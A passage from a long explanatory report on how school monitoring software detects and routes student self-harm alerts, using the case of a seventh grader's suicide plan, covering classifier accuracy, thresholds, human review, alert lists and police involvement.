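There is some evidence against this. Bot Mutiny calls the program "internet-monitoring software", which suggests it watched browsing as well as documents, though the phrase may be imprecise. The New York Times report excerpted on Slashdot also says Emma searched for what a suicide note is. GoGuardian lists search queries first among the things Beacon analyzes, and a product that read Emma's searches would have had a good chance of catching that one. But if she typed the question during an AI Mode chat, the software may not have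 registered it as a search.

Many of Emma's sessions also ran late into the night, when a school that had turned off home monitoring would have seen nothing. As with the document, the software may have sent alerts that nobody read. It probably had access to her documents and to little or none of her AI Mode use, but this is a guess, because nobody has named the product.

The records that could settle the question may no longer exist. Lightspeed keeps student data for 90 days. No public information connects Lightspeed to Emma's school, but under the same 90-day limit, logs from March 17 would have expired in mid-June, more than four months before the family sued, unless someone had saved them.

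### The records Google keeps from schools

The family alleges that Google suppresses chat transcripts and search history for student accounts, although ordinary account holders can see theirs. A school wouldn't need outside software to read a student's chats if Google showed them to the school.

For the Gemini app, the allegation looks too broad. That May, Google (2025) announced that even schools on the free edition of its education software could use Vault, its tool for searching an organization's records, on students' Gemini app conversations. Schools could search the conversations by user and date, and export them. If Emma's school hadn't blocked the app, an administrator could have looked up what she wrote there. The announcement mentions only the app, so the school may have had no such way to read her chats in AI Mode.

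For AI Mode, Google's documentation mostly supports the family. *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* describes a new history that saves students' searches and the AI's responses in their school accounts. Google is due to start rolling it out in November 2026. An older setting, Web & App Activity, is not available to school users under 18. Emma's account therefore probably had no history of her AI Mode chats for her parents or the school to open during the months she was using it. One forum post suggests that schools had noticed. In *GAM to enable Web & App Activity?*, Dannewitz (2025) asked how to turn on the older setting to check students' searches, and thought Google had removed it from the admin console.

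"Suppresses" implies that Google meant to hide the chats. Google could answer that not keeping a child's search history is a normal privacy protection, and many parents would agree. Google's position would be harder to defend if it kept the conversations for its own purposes and withheld them only from families and schools. The lawyers quote several of Emma's messages, so some record survived, but they haven't explained publicly where it came from.

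The new history would help a parent who has the password and thinks to look. But students can delete it or turn it off, and Google doesn't describe any way for an administrator to read it. A girl hiding her distress, as Emma allegedly was, might well have erased it.

### What a school should ask a vendor

Jim Siegl of the Future of Privacy Forum, a former technology architect for a large Virginia school district, told Mollenkamp that schools need to review these contracts carefully. A list of supported products isn't enough to reveal the gaps. A school should get written answers to more specific questions:

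- Does the software read documents, email, searches, AI Mode and each chatbot that students can open, and by which route?
- For AI chats, does it read the replies and every follow-up message? Does a dangerous chat trigger an alert, or does it only appear in a report?
- Which Google or Chrome settings does this depend on, and does anyone get a warning if a setting changes?
- What does the software miss at home, at night, during holidays, on a student's own phone and in a personal account?
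- Does it scan documents that existed before the school connected it, or only new edits?
- Which of these features require a more expensive license?
- How long does the company keep its logs?

The school can then test the answers. A staff member signs in to a test student account and types a phrase that the software should flag into a document, a search, AI Mode and any chatbot the school allows, first in class and then from home at night. The staff who receive alerts need to know about the test. If any of these entries doesn't produce an alert, the school has probably found a gap. If the lawyers are right that alerts at Emma's school were going to a counselor who no longer worked there, a test like this could also have revealed that problem.

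## Deciding which writing should raise an alert

Monitoring software has to pick out the few pieces of student writing that may mean danger from the huge number that don't. Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software*, a sales page, gives a total of 9 billion pieces of content for the 2025–26 school year. That is too much to pay people to read, so a program sorts it first and people check some of what it flags.

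The program may use a list of words, a classifier trained on examples, a language model, or a mix of these. Vendors publish little about which they use. O'Daffer and colleagues found that 10 of 14 companies advertised using AI for flagging, while the other four did not make their automated method clear.

### Word lists, classifiers and language models

The simplest method is to flag any text that contains a word or phrase from a list. This is fast and inexpensive, and a school can see exactly which word triggered an alert. But the method ignores the surrounding words and misses any term that isn't on the list. Some teenagers write "unalive" instead of "kill", sometimes because they know software scans for the usual word, so somebody has to keep the list up to date.

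To train a classifier, people label many texts as dangerous or harmless, and the program learns which combinations of words tend to go with each label. GoGuardian says in *How Beacon Works* that its product uses this method, called supervised learning. A classifier can flag a text that contains none of the obvious words. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a research review, describes a classifier for young people texting a crisis line that used signs such as self-reference, low self-worth and absolute statements. A classifier's accuracy depends on its examples, so one trained on crisis chats, where nearly everyone is in distress, may do badly on a 13-year-old's homework.

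A language model can follow written instructions, such as to flag a text only if the writer seems to be describing their own present intentions. It can also process a whole page at once, which should help it interpret words in context. But a language model costs more to run on each text, and it's harder to find out why it flagged something.

The most relevant recent test used what teenagers had typed on their phones. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026), trained staff labeled 171,468 entries from 22 teenagers. Only 749 of the entries, or 0.44%, were about suicide. A word list that the researchers had adapted to teenage slang found 86% of these, and so did GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model. But the model flagged many more harmless entries. Only 36% of the entries it flagged were about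 suicide, compared with 57% for the word list.

I wouldn't conclude from this that word lists are better in general.

The researchers gave GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, only a few examples, whereas they had developed the list on similar phone data. A current model, or one trained for the task, would probably do better. Still, a school shouldn't assume that software is accurate just because the vendor advertises AI.

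### Why an essay, a song lyric and a real plan can look alike

An essay about the poet Sylvia Plath may mention suicide repeatedly because she died by suicide. The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software* (2022) warns that software may not distinguish a student's research on Plath from a search by a student who is suicidal. Sad song lyrics are often in the first person and the present tense, as a student's plea for help would be. To tell them apart, a reader would want to know whether a teacher had set an assignment, whether the student had copied the lines, and how the student had been lately, but the document contains little of that information.

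A real plan may also contain few alarming words, as Emma's "Funeral" document perhaps did while it held mostly a eulogy and songs.

Ordinary exaggeration can also trigger false alerts. In December 2018, a Texas school district's social media monitoring software flagged a woman's tweet about her cats, "I would die for you" (Herold, 2019, *Schools Are Deploying Massive Digital Surveillance Systems. The Results Are Alarming*).

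Bloom and colleagues measured how much of this a word list picks up. In one group of high-risk teenagers, the list flagged 8,247 entries, and staff read them all. Only 53% were about suicide. Of those, an estimated 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and others were about films, celebrities or a friend in trouble. About 14.5% of the entries about suicide seriously expressed the writer's own active, current suicidal thoughts or behavior, or roughly one in thirteen of all flagged entries. Some of the others, such as passive wishes to be dead, would also worry a counselor.

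The abbreviation "kms", for "kill myself", appeared both in complaints about a missed bus and in serious statements. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to pick out the serious, current, first-person entries. It found 65% of them, but only about a third of the entries it flagged met those criteria. Even the human coders found it hard to judge intent without more context.

Filtering out jokes would remove many false alarms, and teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behavior joked about suicide no more often than those without one. But the researchers point out that a joke can still come from someone vulnerable.

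Schools where students write a lot of fiction and poetry may get more alerts. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent alerts about 10% or so of students in Vancouver, Washington, within a year, but about 25% or so at the district's arts school. The principal's office there called in one student over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Creative writing may explain the higher rate, but the students could also have had more problems or written more on their school accounts.

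### Scores and thresholds

A classifier typically gives each text a score, say from 0 to 1, for how closely it resembles the dangerous examples. The software flags any text that scores at or above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more students in danger but also flags more harmless writing. Changing it doesn't make the classifier better at distinguishing dangerous writing from harmless writing.

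A school may be able to change the effective threshold for alerts without seeing a score. GoGuardian's *Alert Phases* describes five categories of alert. "Suicide Ideation" covers statements such as wanting to die, and "Active Planning", the most severe, covers signs that a student is planning self-harm. GoGuardian requires notifications for Active Planning but makes them optional for the other four. If a school turns those off, the software may not notify anyone when a student writes that she wants to die but mentions no plan.

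*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares three tools that make this trade-off very differently. The comparison used 1,800 simulated messages, half of them representing people in a mental health crisis. One tool came from Verily, a health technology company that employs all but one of the researchers.

| Tool | Crisis messages missed, of 900 | Harmless messages flagged, of 900 | Share of flags that would be correct if 2% of messages were crises |
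|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 9 | 7 | 72% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 523 | 1 | 90% |
| NVIDIA's safety model | 217 | 220 | 6% |

A school that looked only at how often flags were correct would choose OpenAI's tool, which missed more than half of the crises. It missed so many partly because it is a general moderation tool and doesn't cover all the kinds of crisis in the test.

Verily's filter did very well at catching crises and leaving harmless messages unflagged when tested on messages Verily had created, in which 91% of the crises were explicit. On messages from an outside dataset, it still caught 98% of crises but wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless messages. At those rates, if 2% of messages were crises, only about one flag in eight would be correct. Schools should expect a similar drop in accuracy when a vendor quotes results from its own test data.

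### What happens when few students are in danger

The base rate, the share of all students who are in danger in a given period, strongly affects how many alerts are false alarms. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 students, 20 are in acute danger during one term. The software catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the other students, and every flag leads to an alert. These figures were chosen to show the arithmetic and don't describe any real product.

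The software flags 16 of the 20 students in acute danger and misses 4. It also flags 1% of the other 9,980 students, which is about 100 false alarms. Staff therefore get about 116 alerts, of which only about one in seven concerns a student in acute danger.

If the software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other students, there would be about 10 false alarms. With the same 16 true alerts, 62% of all alerts would be true. A better classifier might reduce false alarms this much without missing more students in danger, but a school that only raises the threshold will usually lose some true alerts. If the stricter threshold caught only half of the students in danger, the school would avoid 90 false alarms but miss 10 students instead of 4.

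| Assumed setting | True alerts | Missed cases | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold: catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 19 | 1 | 499 | 4% |
| First example: catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 16 | 4 | 100 | 14% |
| Better classifier: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 16 | 4 | 10 | 62% |
| Stricter threshold: catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

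Missing six more students to avoid 90 false alarms seems a terrible trade, and most schools would probably refuse it if a false alarm meant only a short talk with a counselor. But the looser threshold isn't automatically the safest. Staff who get more than 500 alerts in a term may read them late or carelessly, and then some of the 19 true alerts won't help anyone.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge these programs. In the same district, a program that never flagged anybody would be 99.8% accurate, because it would be right about 9,980 of the 10,000 students, but it would miss all 20 students in danger.

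The assumed 1% is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because it is a share of students, while the software checks individual texts. If each student writes 1,000 harmless texts in a term and the software's mistakes are independent, it can wrongly flag only about one text in 100,000 to keep the share of wrongly flagged students to 1%. The word list in Bloom and colleagues' test wrongly flagged nearly 3 harmless entries per 1,000. School assignments would probably trigger it less often than high-risk teenagers' private messages, but the error rate would have to be nearly 300 times lower.

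The same researchers found that a larger share of the list's flags was wrong in a younger group with less severe problems, because only 0.06% of that group's entries were about suicide.

### What human review adds

Human review lets a company keep the software's threshold for flagging low without sending every flag to the school. Bryan and Lurye report that Gaggle's software sends a screenshot of the flagged text to a reviewer, who alerts the school if the problem might be serious. Gaggle says its reviewers sent alerts for less than 3% of what its AI flagged in one school year, which would mean they set aside more than 30 flags for every alert.

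*Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for hospital notes. A language model first labels each note "yes", "no" or "unsure" for self-harm, and those labelled "yes" or "unsure" go on to a closer analysis, also by a language model. In both arrangements, the first stage should let doubtful cases through, because the cases it rejects never reach the second.

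A human reviewer can often recognize a famous lyric, or see from the rest of the page that it is an essay. According to Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, reviewers check the context and decide how serious the concern is. An undated copy of Gaggle's guidelines includes a category for appropriate schoolwork and directs reviewers to err on the side of caution when they are unsure. But a reviewer at an outside company doesn't know the student. A counselor who does may recognize at once that a text is part of a class project, or that it is out of character.

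Gaggle's sales page advertises "Less Than 1% False Positives" with human review. But *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that school officials in Lawrence, Kansas, judged almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework. The company may count false positives differently. An alert for a mild swear word could be correct under its rules but useless to a principal, so a school should ask what the 1% is a percentage of.

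Many schools don't get outside review. O'Daffer and colleagues found it at only 6 of 14 companies. They listed Gaggle among the companies without it, which conflicts with Gaggle's own pages and the reporting from Vancouver, so the real number is probably at least seven. Coverage can also depend on the contract. According to Blocksi's *AI Flagged Issues*, schools with a standard account must have their own staff check the AI's flags. GoGuardian's safety team reviews Active Planning alerts only if the school has its round-the-clock service.

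### Whether a student's earlier writing helps

A student's activity over several months might reveal more than a single text. In *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues (2021) looked for patterns in such activity, using data from the monitoring company Bark. The researchers came from Bark and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Their data ran from July 2019 to May 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

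The researchers started with 227 students whose writing had triggered a severe alert, meaning it indicated an imminent or recent suicide attempt or self-harm. Reviewers had confirmed that the students were writing about themselves. For each student, the researchers chose five comparison students, 1,135 in all, who attended the same school, had come under monitoring on the same day and had similar levels of activity in email, Google Drive and Chrome. Matching on activity matters because a student who writes more gives the software more to flag. The researchers then compared what Bark had flagged in each group before the date of the severe alert.

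All eight kinds of flagged content were associated with a later severe alert. The figures below are odds ratios, adjusted for age, sex and amount of activity, and a ratio of 1 would mean no association. Each figure corresponds to a roughly 2.7-fold increase in the share of a student's activity that Bark had flagged for that kind of content.

| Earlier flagged content | Odds ratio for a later severe alert |
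|---|---|
| Depression | 1.82 |
| Less severe suicide or self-harm content | 1.76 |
| Profanity | 1.70 |
| Sexual content | 1.50 |
| Cyberbullying | 1.49 |
| Violence | 1.39 |
| Hate speech | 1.22 |
| Drugs | 1.17 |

When the researchers analyzed all eight kinds of flagged content together, only depression, profanity and sexual content were still clearly and independently associated with severe alerts. The number of different kinds a student had mattered much more. Compared with students who had none, students with one kind had about 4 times the odds of a severe alert, those with three had 15 times the odds, and those with five or more had 79 times the odds. The last figure is imprecise, with a plausible range of 34 to 180.

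This suggests that software could do better by combining weak signs over time. But the risk can be small even at 79 times the odds. If one in 10,000 students with no flagged content later triggered a severe alert (an assumed figure), fewer than 1% of students in the highest group would do so.

The study also doesn't show how many of these students harmed themselves, because it had no hospital records and its outcome was another Bark alert. Bark's software therefore supplied both the warning signs and the event they were supposed to predict. A student who wrote bluntly about everything might trigger more alerts of every kind than an equally troubled student who kept quiet.

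### How many AI chats get flagged

Securly, another monitoring company, has published figures on students' use of AI chatbots, mostly from the winter when Emma's use grew. Its *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026) covers 1,196,304 conversations in 1,312 districts between December 1, 2025, and February 20, 2026. Securly's software flagged 24,174 student messages, about one for every 50 conversations, for possible self-harm, violence or bullying.

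The share for searches was 0.4%, according to *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026). Students may well confide more in a chatbot than in a search box, but a conversation can also contain many messages, which gives the software more chances to flag something. Securly's chief executive, Tammy Wincup, told Klein that it was too early to explain the difference, and that the company had spent years refining its detection for searches while its work on AI chats was brand new. False alarms could therefore account for some of the gap.

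Averaged over all 1,312 districts, the flags come to about 18 per district in twelve weeks, or one or two a week. But the flags came only from districts that also used Securly Aware, the company's safety product, so the average for those districts was probably higher. Securly doesn't say how many used it. If half did, their average would be about 37 in twelve weeks. A large district would get far more flags than a small one, and these figures don't include alerts from email, documents and searches.

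The rate was still about 2% in the spring. Securly's *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026), which extends the count to April 17, reports 47,429 flagged messages in 2,252,476 conversations.

These data cover only Securly customers that had turned on its AI dashboard, so they aren't representative of American students. They also leave out what students write to chatbots on their own phones. Securly sells the product that produced the flags, and it doesn't report how many turned out to be real. The 2% is a share of conversations, and one student could account for many flags, so the figure doesn't show what share of students are in danger.

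The flag rate also varies by chatbot. In the winter data, ChatGPT accounted for 42% of conversations but 81% of flags. Securly's own school chatbot had 28% of conversations and under 2% of flags, perhaps because students used it mainly for schoolwork. All 24,174 flags came from six services, and AI Mode isn't one of them.

### How a school can tell that its threshold is wrong

A school can't look up how often its monitoring software is wrong. *Time* reported that no study had followed up flagged students to check whether they were really at risk, or counted the at-risk students the software missed. In January 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Monitoring Software for Suicide Risk in Schools* still found too little data to judge how well these tools identify students at risk. Newer studies of phone messages and simulated crises are useful, but they didn't test the products schools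 buy.

The school's own records are therefore its best evidence. District Administration, summarizing advice from the research organization RAND, recommends tracking what happens after each alert, including false positives. A counselor could record which words triggered the alert and whether the student was in immediate danger, needed other help, or was fine.

The threshold is probably too low if most alerts lead to nothing and the same harmless causes recur, such as a novel that a whole class is reading. Another sign is that staff have begun to close alerts without opening the text, or leave them until the next day. *Orwell's Classroom*, a report by the advocacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, quotes a school administrator as saying of Bark, "We got tons of alerts, but they were all false positives." But some false alarms are normal. In the example above, a school that insisted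 that most alerts be real would have to reject the setting that caught 16 of 20 students.

A threshold that is too high is harder to notice, because a missed case produces no alert. The clearest sign is when a school learns of a student's crisis from a friend, a parent or a hospital, then finds warnings in the student's school account that the software could read but didn't flag. The school should check for this after every such crisis. It should also suspect the threshold is too high if all its alerts concern explicit statements, or if alerts almost stop after someone changes a setting.

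A large high school that gets no self-harm alerts all year probably has a problem with the software, its settings or the delivery of its alerts. Sumner and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 18.8% of American high school students said they had seriously considered attempting suicide. Many of them would never write about it on a school account, but in a large school some probably would.

A school could also ask the vendor to have trained reviewers read a random sample of texts that scored just below the threshold. If several are worrying, the threshold is too high. These reviews would expose more private writing to strangers, so the sample should be small and the reviewers shouldn't see names unless they find a real danger.

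At some schools, the software will flag too many essays and still miss students in danger. Changing the alert threshold would reduce one problem but worsen the other. These schools need a better classifier, more human review, or software that can read more of the context.

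## Getting an alert to an adult who can act

A correct flag helps only once an adult who can reach the student knows about it. In most systems, a reviewer at the software company or the school decides how urgent the flag is. The company then emails or phones people on a list the school has drawn up, and one of them contacts the student, the parents or the police. If the family's lawyers are right, the problem in Emma's case was with the school's list.

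### Email or telephone

Companies mostly save phone calls for the most urgent alerts. According to an undated copy of Gaggle's guidelines, a reviewer phones the school about an imminent suicide plan but sends an email about suicidal thoughts without signs of an imminent threat. Lightspeed Systems' *Lightspeed Alert* lists four levels of risk: low, medium, high and imminent. A plan, specific details or a goodbye letter can qualify a threat as imminent, and the company then phones the school. It sends an email summary for a high risk.

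A call can wake someone up, and the company learns at once whether anybody answered. An email can give several people more detail, but it may sit unread until morning or land in a spam folder. Calling about every alert would wake counselors over song lyrics, and some would stop answering. It therefore makes sense to call about urgent alerts and email about the rest, but a lot depends on which alerts the company treats as urgent. Emma's "Funeral" document might have led only to an email at first, and to a call once she had written something more explicit.

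BPS101's *7:190-AP8 Lightspeed Alert Response Procedure*, a proposed policy for the school district in Batavia, Illinois, requires immediate action on alerts rated imminent. But if one rated high arrives outside school hours, the principal reviews it the next school day. An alert that arrived at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 62 hours, until 8 a.m. on Monday.

Companies also differ in how much the message reveals. GoGuardian names the student in its alert email but leaves out the flagged text, which staff can read only after logging in. Lightspeed sends a text message with a link that opens the full details without a login, according to Lightspeed Systems' *Introducing SMS Notifications*. Lightspeed's method is faster, but if a phone number is out of date, a stranger could read a student's private writing.

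### Who is on the list

GoGuardian's *Beacon 24/7 FAQ* recommends keeping at least two staff members on call at all times, all trained in the school's suicide prevention plan. It also recommends a "Last Responder", who must be reachable at any hour in case nobody else answers. Teachers and IT staff are usually not on the on-call list. Under Batavia's proposal, principals review high alerts first and pass any that look serious to student support staff.

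A principal can quickly find out whether a worrying text was a class assignment, and has the authority to act. But principals also handle discipline. A teacher told researchers writing in Time that a school had suspended a student with a mental health problem instead of arranging a meeting with a counselor. Counselors are the better first contact for signs of suicide, if they have the time. In Neosho, Missouri, the director of counseling spent about a quarter of his work hours on alerts, and other counselors spent about a third of theirs, according to Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024). Littleton Public Schools in Colorado, which had six student suicides in four years, employs someone full time to investigate alerts, according to EdTech Magazine's *How Digital Monitoring Became One School District's Warning System* (2025). Most small districts couldn't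 afford that, and even a full-time employee needs a backup.

According to GoGuardian's *Configure a Beacon 24/7 Escalation List*, if the first person on the list doesn't answer, a specialist leaves a voicemail, calls again after a minute, and moves to the next person if there is still no answer. If each attempt takes about a minute, each person who doesn't answer delays the alert by about three minutes.

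Other companies may call the police when they can't reach anyone on a school's contact list. Securly's January 2025 setup guide told schools that it might then ask police for a wellness check, a visit to see whether someone is safe. But its undated back-to-school instructions say it will no longer call police unless the school has added them as a contact, so a school that set up its list under the older rule may be counting on a backup it no longer has. Linewize's *Considerations and Best Practices* also leaves it to schools to arrange police backup, with a written agreement.

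| Company | If nobody on the school's list answers an urgent call |
|---|---|
| GoGuardian | Leaves everyone a voicemail and sends an email |
| Lightspeed Systems | Calls local police |
| Securly | Calls police only if the school has listed them |
| Linewize | Calls police only if the school has arranged it |

### Nights and holidays

Some districts get most of their serious alerts outside school hours, according to Linewize. At those times, a school can keep its own staff on call, send urgent alerts to the police, or pause the service.

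Staff on call know the students and can phone a parent, but they give up their evenings, and many counselors don't work in the summer. Gaggle sells an optional service that notifies local authorities of imminent threats outside school hours and informs the school on the next business day. The company quotes a school official who said that a student wrote an email at about 1 a.m. and child welfare workers visited her family before 4 a.m. The workers judged that she would very probably have taken her own life within a day. A customer's story on a sales page is weak evidence of how well the service usually works, but a counselor who first read the email at 8 a.m. would have responded more than four hours after that visit.

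Pausing the service spares the staff and avoids a promise the school can't keep, but families may not know about the pause. A school can also create a gap by accident. If a GoGuardian customer has no one on call at certain hours, the company sends only emails and texts during those hours. Lightspeed Systems' *Will human review monitor alerts outside of school hours?* explains that the company's reviewers work around the clock but check a school's alerts at night only if the school's settings call for it.

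### Reaching the parents

GoGuardian, Lightspeed and Securly leave calling parents to the school or the police. Linewize gives the school only a student's username in an emergency, so whoever takes the call must be able to look up the family's phone number and address at night.

This makes sense because a reviewer in another state doesn't know whether the student's home is safe, and a counselor can explain an alert to a frightened parent much better than a stranger can. But the extra step takes time, and at night the parents are usually the adults closest to the child, as in Emma's case. For an urgent alert about a student at home, the school should normally call the parents first. The main exception is when it suspects someone at home is abusing the child.

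### How Emma's alert went astray

The accounts conflict on who received the alert. If it went to a former counselor, as the lawyers say, that person probably had no access to the records a current employee would use to find the parents' number, but acted on the alert anyway.

The outcome would otherwise have depended on how the software sent the alert and whether anyone else was on the list to receive it, and neither detail is public.

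| If the former counselor had | One recipient, by email | Several recipients, by phone |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the alert | Nobody at the school finds out that evening | The company calls the next person |
| Had a closed address or a dead number | The email bounces, and perhaps nobody reads the error message | The company calls the next person |
| Answered and then done nothing | The software may show the alert as read | The calls stop |

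The last case is the hardest to detect. GoGuardian asks the person who answers to confirm responsibility for the alert, and the status bar on its alert page then ends with "Successfully Contacted". If a former employee confirmed out of confusion and did nothing, the record could look the same as if a current counselor had helped the student.

Schools normally close an employee's account when the employee leaves. If Emma's school had closed the counselor's email account but left the address on the alert list, and there was no other recipient, the alert would have reached nobody. So she may have been lucky that the school had neither closed the account nor updated the alert list. But if the alert went to the counselor's own phone, closing the account would have made no difference.

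Without the alert, the school's next chance to learn of Emma's plan would probably have been Wednesday morning, if someone had checked the dashboard. Her father might have noticed something on Tuesday evening, and nobody can know whether she would have acted on the plan. But she was writing the note on Tuesday, so a warning on Wednesday could have been too late.

### Four checks that would catch the fault

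The first check is to take people off the alert list on their last day and put a current employee in their place. A general checklist for departing staff can miss this. EduTech's *Staff Departure Checklist*, from North Dakota's education technology service, starts with removing the person's access to all applications. But someone who can no longer log in to the monitoring software may still get its alerts, so the checklist needs a separate line for the alert list. Securly tells schools to remove former employees from the list when preparing for a new school year, and Gaggle (2025) calls keeping these contacts up to date "a critical safety measure". A review in August 2025 would have caught the fault at Emma's school about seven months before the alert.

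The second check is that the alert list has at least two current recipients. If each person misses 30% of urgent calls (an assumed figure) and the misses are independent, a list of one fails 30% of the time, a list of two 9%, and a list of three about 3%. In practice the misses aren't independent, because colleagues go to the same meetings and take the same holidays. Two counselors may also leave in the same summer. GoGuardian's *Best Practices* advises schools to list personal numbers, because nobody answers an office line at night, and to set phones to let the company's calls through Do Not Disturb. The drawback is that a personal number still works after its owner has left the school.

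Third, the school should keep sending test alerts after it first checks what the software can read. Lightspeed will turn on human review only if a school has had at least one alert in the past six months, which can be a test. This confirms that the software can produce an alert, but not that the right person gets it. Software companies have more practice with this problem because their engineers take turns being on call for breakdowns. GitLab's *Preparation for US Government On-Call Shift* has support staff send themselves a test page in the week before a shift. A school could send a test alert every month, sometimes in the evening, and count the test as passed only if a current employee replies.

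Finally, the school should record how many minutes pass between the flag and contact with the family. Securly's *On-Call* page advertises emergency notifications in under five minutes, but that covers only the company's part. The school should also record when a current employee replied, when someone reached a parent, and when an adult was with the student. The record should include each person's name and job, because otherwise a quick reply from someone who no longer works there would look like a success. The school can also use these times to limit how long an alert goes unanswered. GitLab, for example, sends an alert to the manager on call if nobody has acknowledged it after 10 minutes.

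None of this costs much. The monthly test might take a few minutes, and the staff form needs one more line.

### What trained staff do next

The Regulatory Review summarizes work in which Sara Collins and her coauthors warn that identifying at-risk students achieves nothing without other support, and may do harm. The American Academy of Pediatrics refers schools to a model policy from the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention. Under that policy, a school psychologist, counselor or social worker sees the student the same school day, and an adult stays with the student until the assessment is over.

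The staff member talks to the student in private, explains what prompted the conversation, and asks directly about suicide. Research has not found that asking puts the idea into a young person's head. Three short questionnaires are in common use, and they help staff cover the important points and judge how urgent the danger is.

| Questionnaire | What it asks | Who may give it |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia scale, screening version | Up to six questions about wishes to be dead, suicidal thoughts, intent, plans and past behavior | Anyone who has learned how to use it, including teachers |
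| Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) | Four yes-or-no questions, and a fifth about current thoughts if any answer is yes | Designed for nurses and other medical staff; trained school staff also use it |
| PHQ-9, adapted for teenagers | Nine questions about depression, one of them about thoughts of death or self-harm | The student fills it in, and a trained professional follows up |

These are screening tools, and only a mental health professional can fully assess a student's risk. Answering "no" doesn't prove that a student is safe. Emma was allegedly hiding her distress from everyone around her, and might well have answered no to every question. If a student has written a plan or a goodbye letter, staff should take it seriously however the student answers.

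Some schools have automated part of this. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a chatbot that detects possible danger and asks the student about it. If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot gives a questionnaire such as the Columbia scale, refers the student to a crisis line, helps write a safety plan and notifies school staff. If the student denies it, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours, which could be too slow if the student is hiding a plan for that night.

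The school tells the parents what it knows that same day. If it suspects abuse at home, it calls child protective services instead. Staff ask the parents to lock up or remove anything the student could use for self-harm, and help them arrange an evaluation, at an emergency department if the danger is immediate. When a student is at home at night, the parents have to do most of this themselves, perhaps with a counselor on the phone.

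Before the student comes back, the school meets with the student and the parents. They agree on who will check in and how often, how to handle missed work, and which teachers need to know. For a student like Emma, they should also decide what she can open on her school Chromebook, because otherwise she would still have access to AI Mode.

A 2020 North Carolina law requires some of this preparation. Public schools must have a plan for students' mental health, train staff in suicide prevention and other topics, and give staff who work with grades 6 to 12 a protocol for referring students at risk of suicide. The training takes at least six hours at first and two hours a year after that. If Emma's school was public, the protocol should have covered her as a seventh grader. But the law has no rule about who receives alerts from monitoring software, so a school could comply and still send them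 to a former employee. The law also protects schools from paying damages for mistakes in carrying out these duties, except in cases such as gross negligence.

### When the police respond

The Time researchers found that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to local police on weekends and holidays, when no staff are available to read them. Richardson ISD's *After Hours* says that school staff in Richardson, Texas, who learn after hours that a student is in crisis look up the family's details and call the police non-emergency number. Officers check on the student and drive them to a hospital if necessary, and the school counselor follows up the next school morning.

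A police visit can be the first the family hears of any problem. The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* describes a mother in Neosho, Missouri, who woke before dawn to a police flashlight at her window. The officer needed to check on her 16-year-old. The mother hadn't known that the district's software was tracking what her child typed.

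The best available figures on what happens after an alert come from Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students. Lurye reports that the district's school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospital examinations. That is about one for every seven alerts, or 18 a year. The examinations took place under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets police and certain others send a person for a mental health examination without consent if the person may be a danger to themselves or others. A facility can hold someone for up to three days.

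The share of alerts that were real may be higher or lower than one in seven. A student whose parents agree to an evaluation, as Emma's did, needn't be examined involuntarily and so wouldn't be among the 72, however serious the danger. An officer may also have sent some students for examination who were in no danger. The figures don't include how many alerts the district handled without its safety program, or how the students did afterward.

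The case for involving the police is that they work all night, can reach a home within minutes and can act when parents don't answer or refuse help. Some of the 72 students may be alive because the police were involved. But Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging rather than helpful. A student who has been through one may be less willing to confide in an adult again. The American Academy of Pediatrics adds that contact with police could have lasting consequences for students of color, whom schools already discipline disproportionately.

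Fear of blame also pushes schools toward calling the police. Reason reports that a guidance counselor told a girl's mother she'd had no choice but to call them, because she could not have forgiven herself if the girl had come to harm. Almost anyone in her position would feel the same, so a school should decide in advance whom to call and in what order. Securly's *Have a plan for what to do when nobody answers* suggests keeping the numbers of mental health crisis teams on hand along with the police number. If the parents can't be reached, a crisis team is usually the better choice where one can arrive quickly. The school should call the police first when a student may already be acting on a plan and no adult is close enough to help.

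## Whether monitoring protects students, and what it costs them

Emma's parents got to her in time because a program flagged her writing, and counselors elsewhere can describe other students they found the same way. It is much harder to establish whether fewer students die in schools that use this software, and few researchers have tried.

### What would count as proof

The most convincing test would compare similar schools with and without monitoring, and count deaths, suicide attempts and emergency visits for self-harm in each group. A state could draw lots to decide which districts get the software this year and which get it next year. The two groups would then differ only by chance in wealth, staffing and how worried their school boards were. Researchers should also count harms, such as police visits to students who were in no danger.

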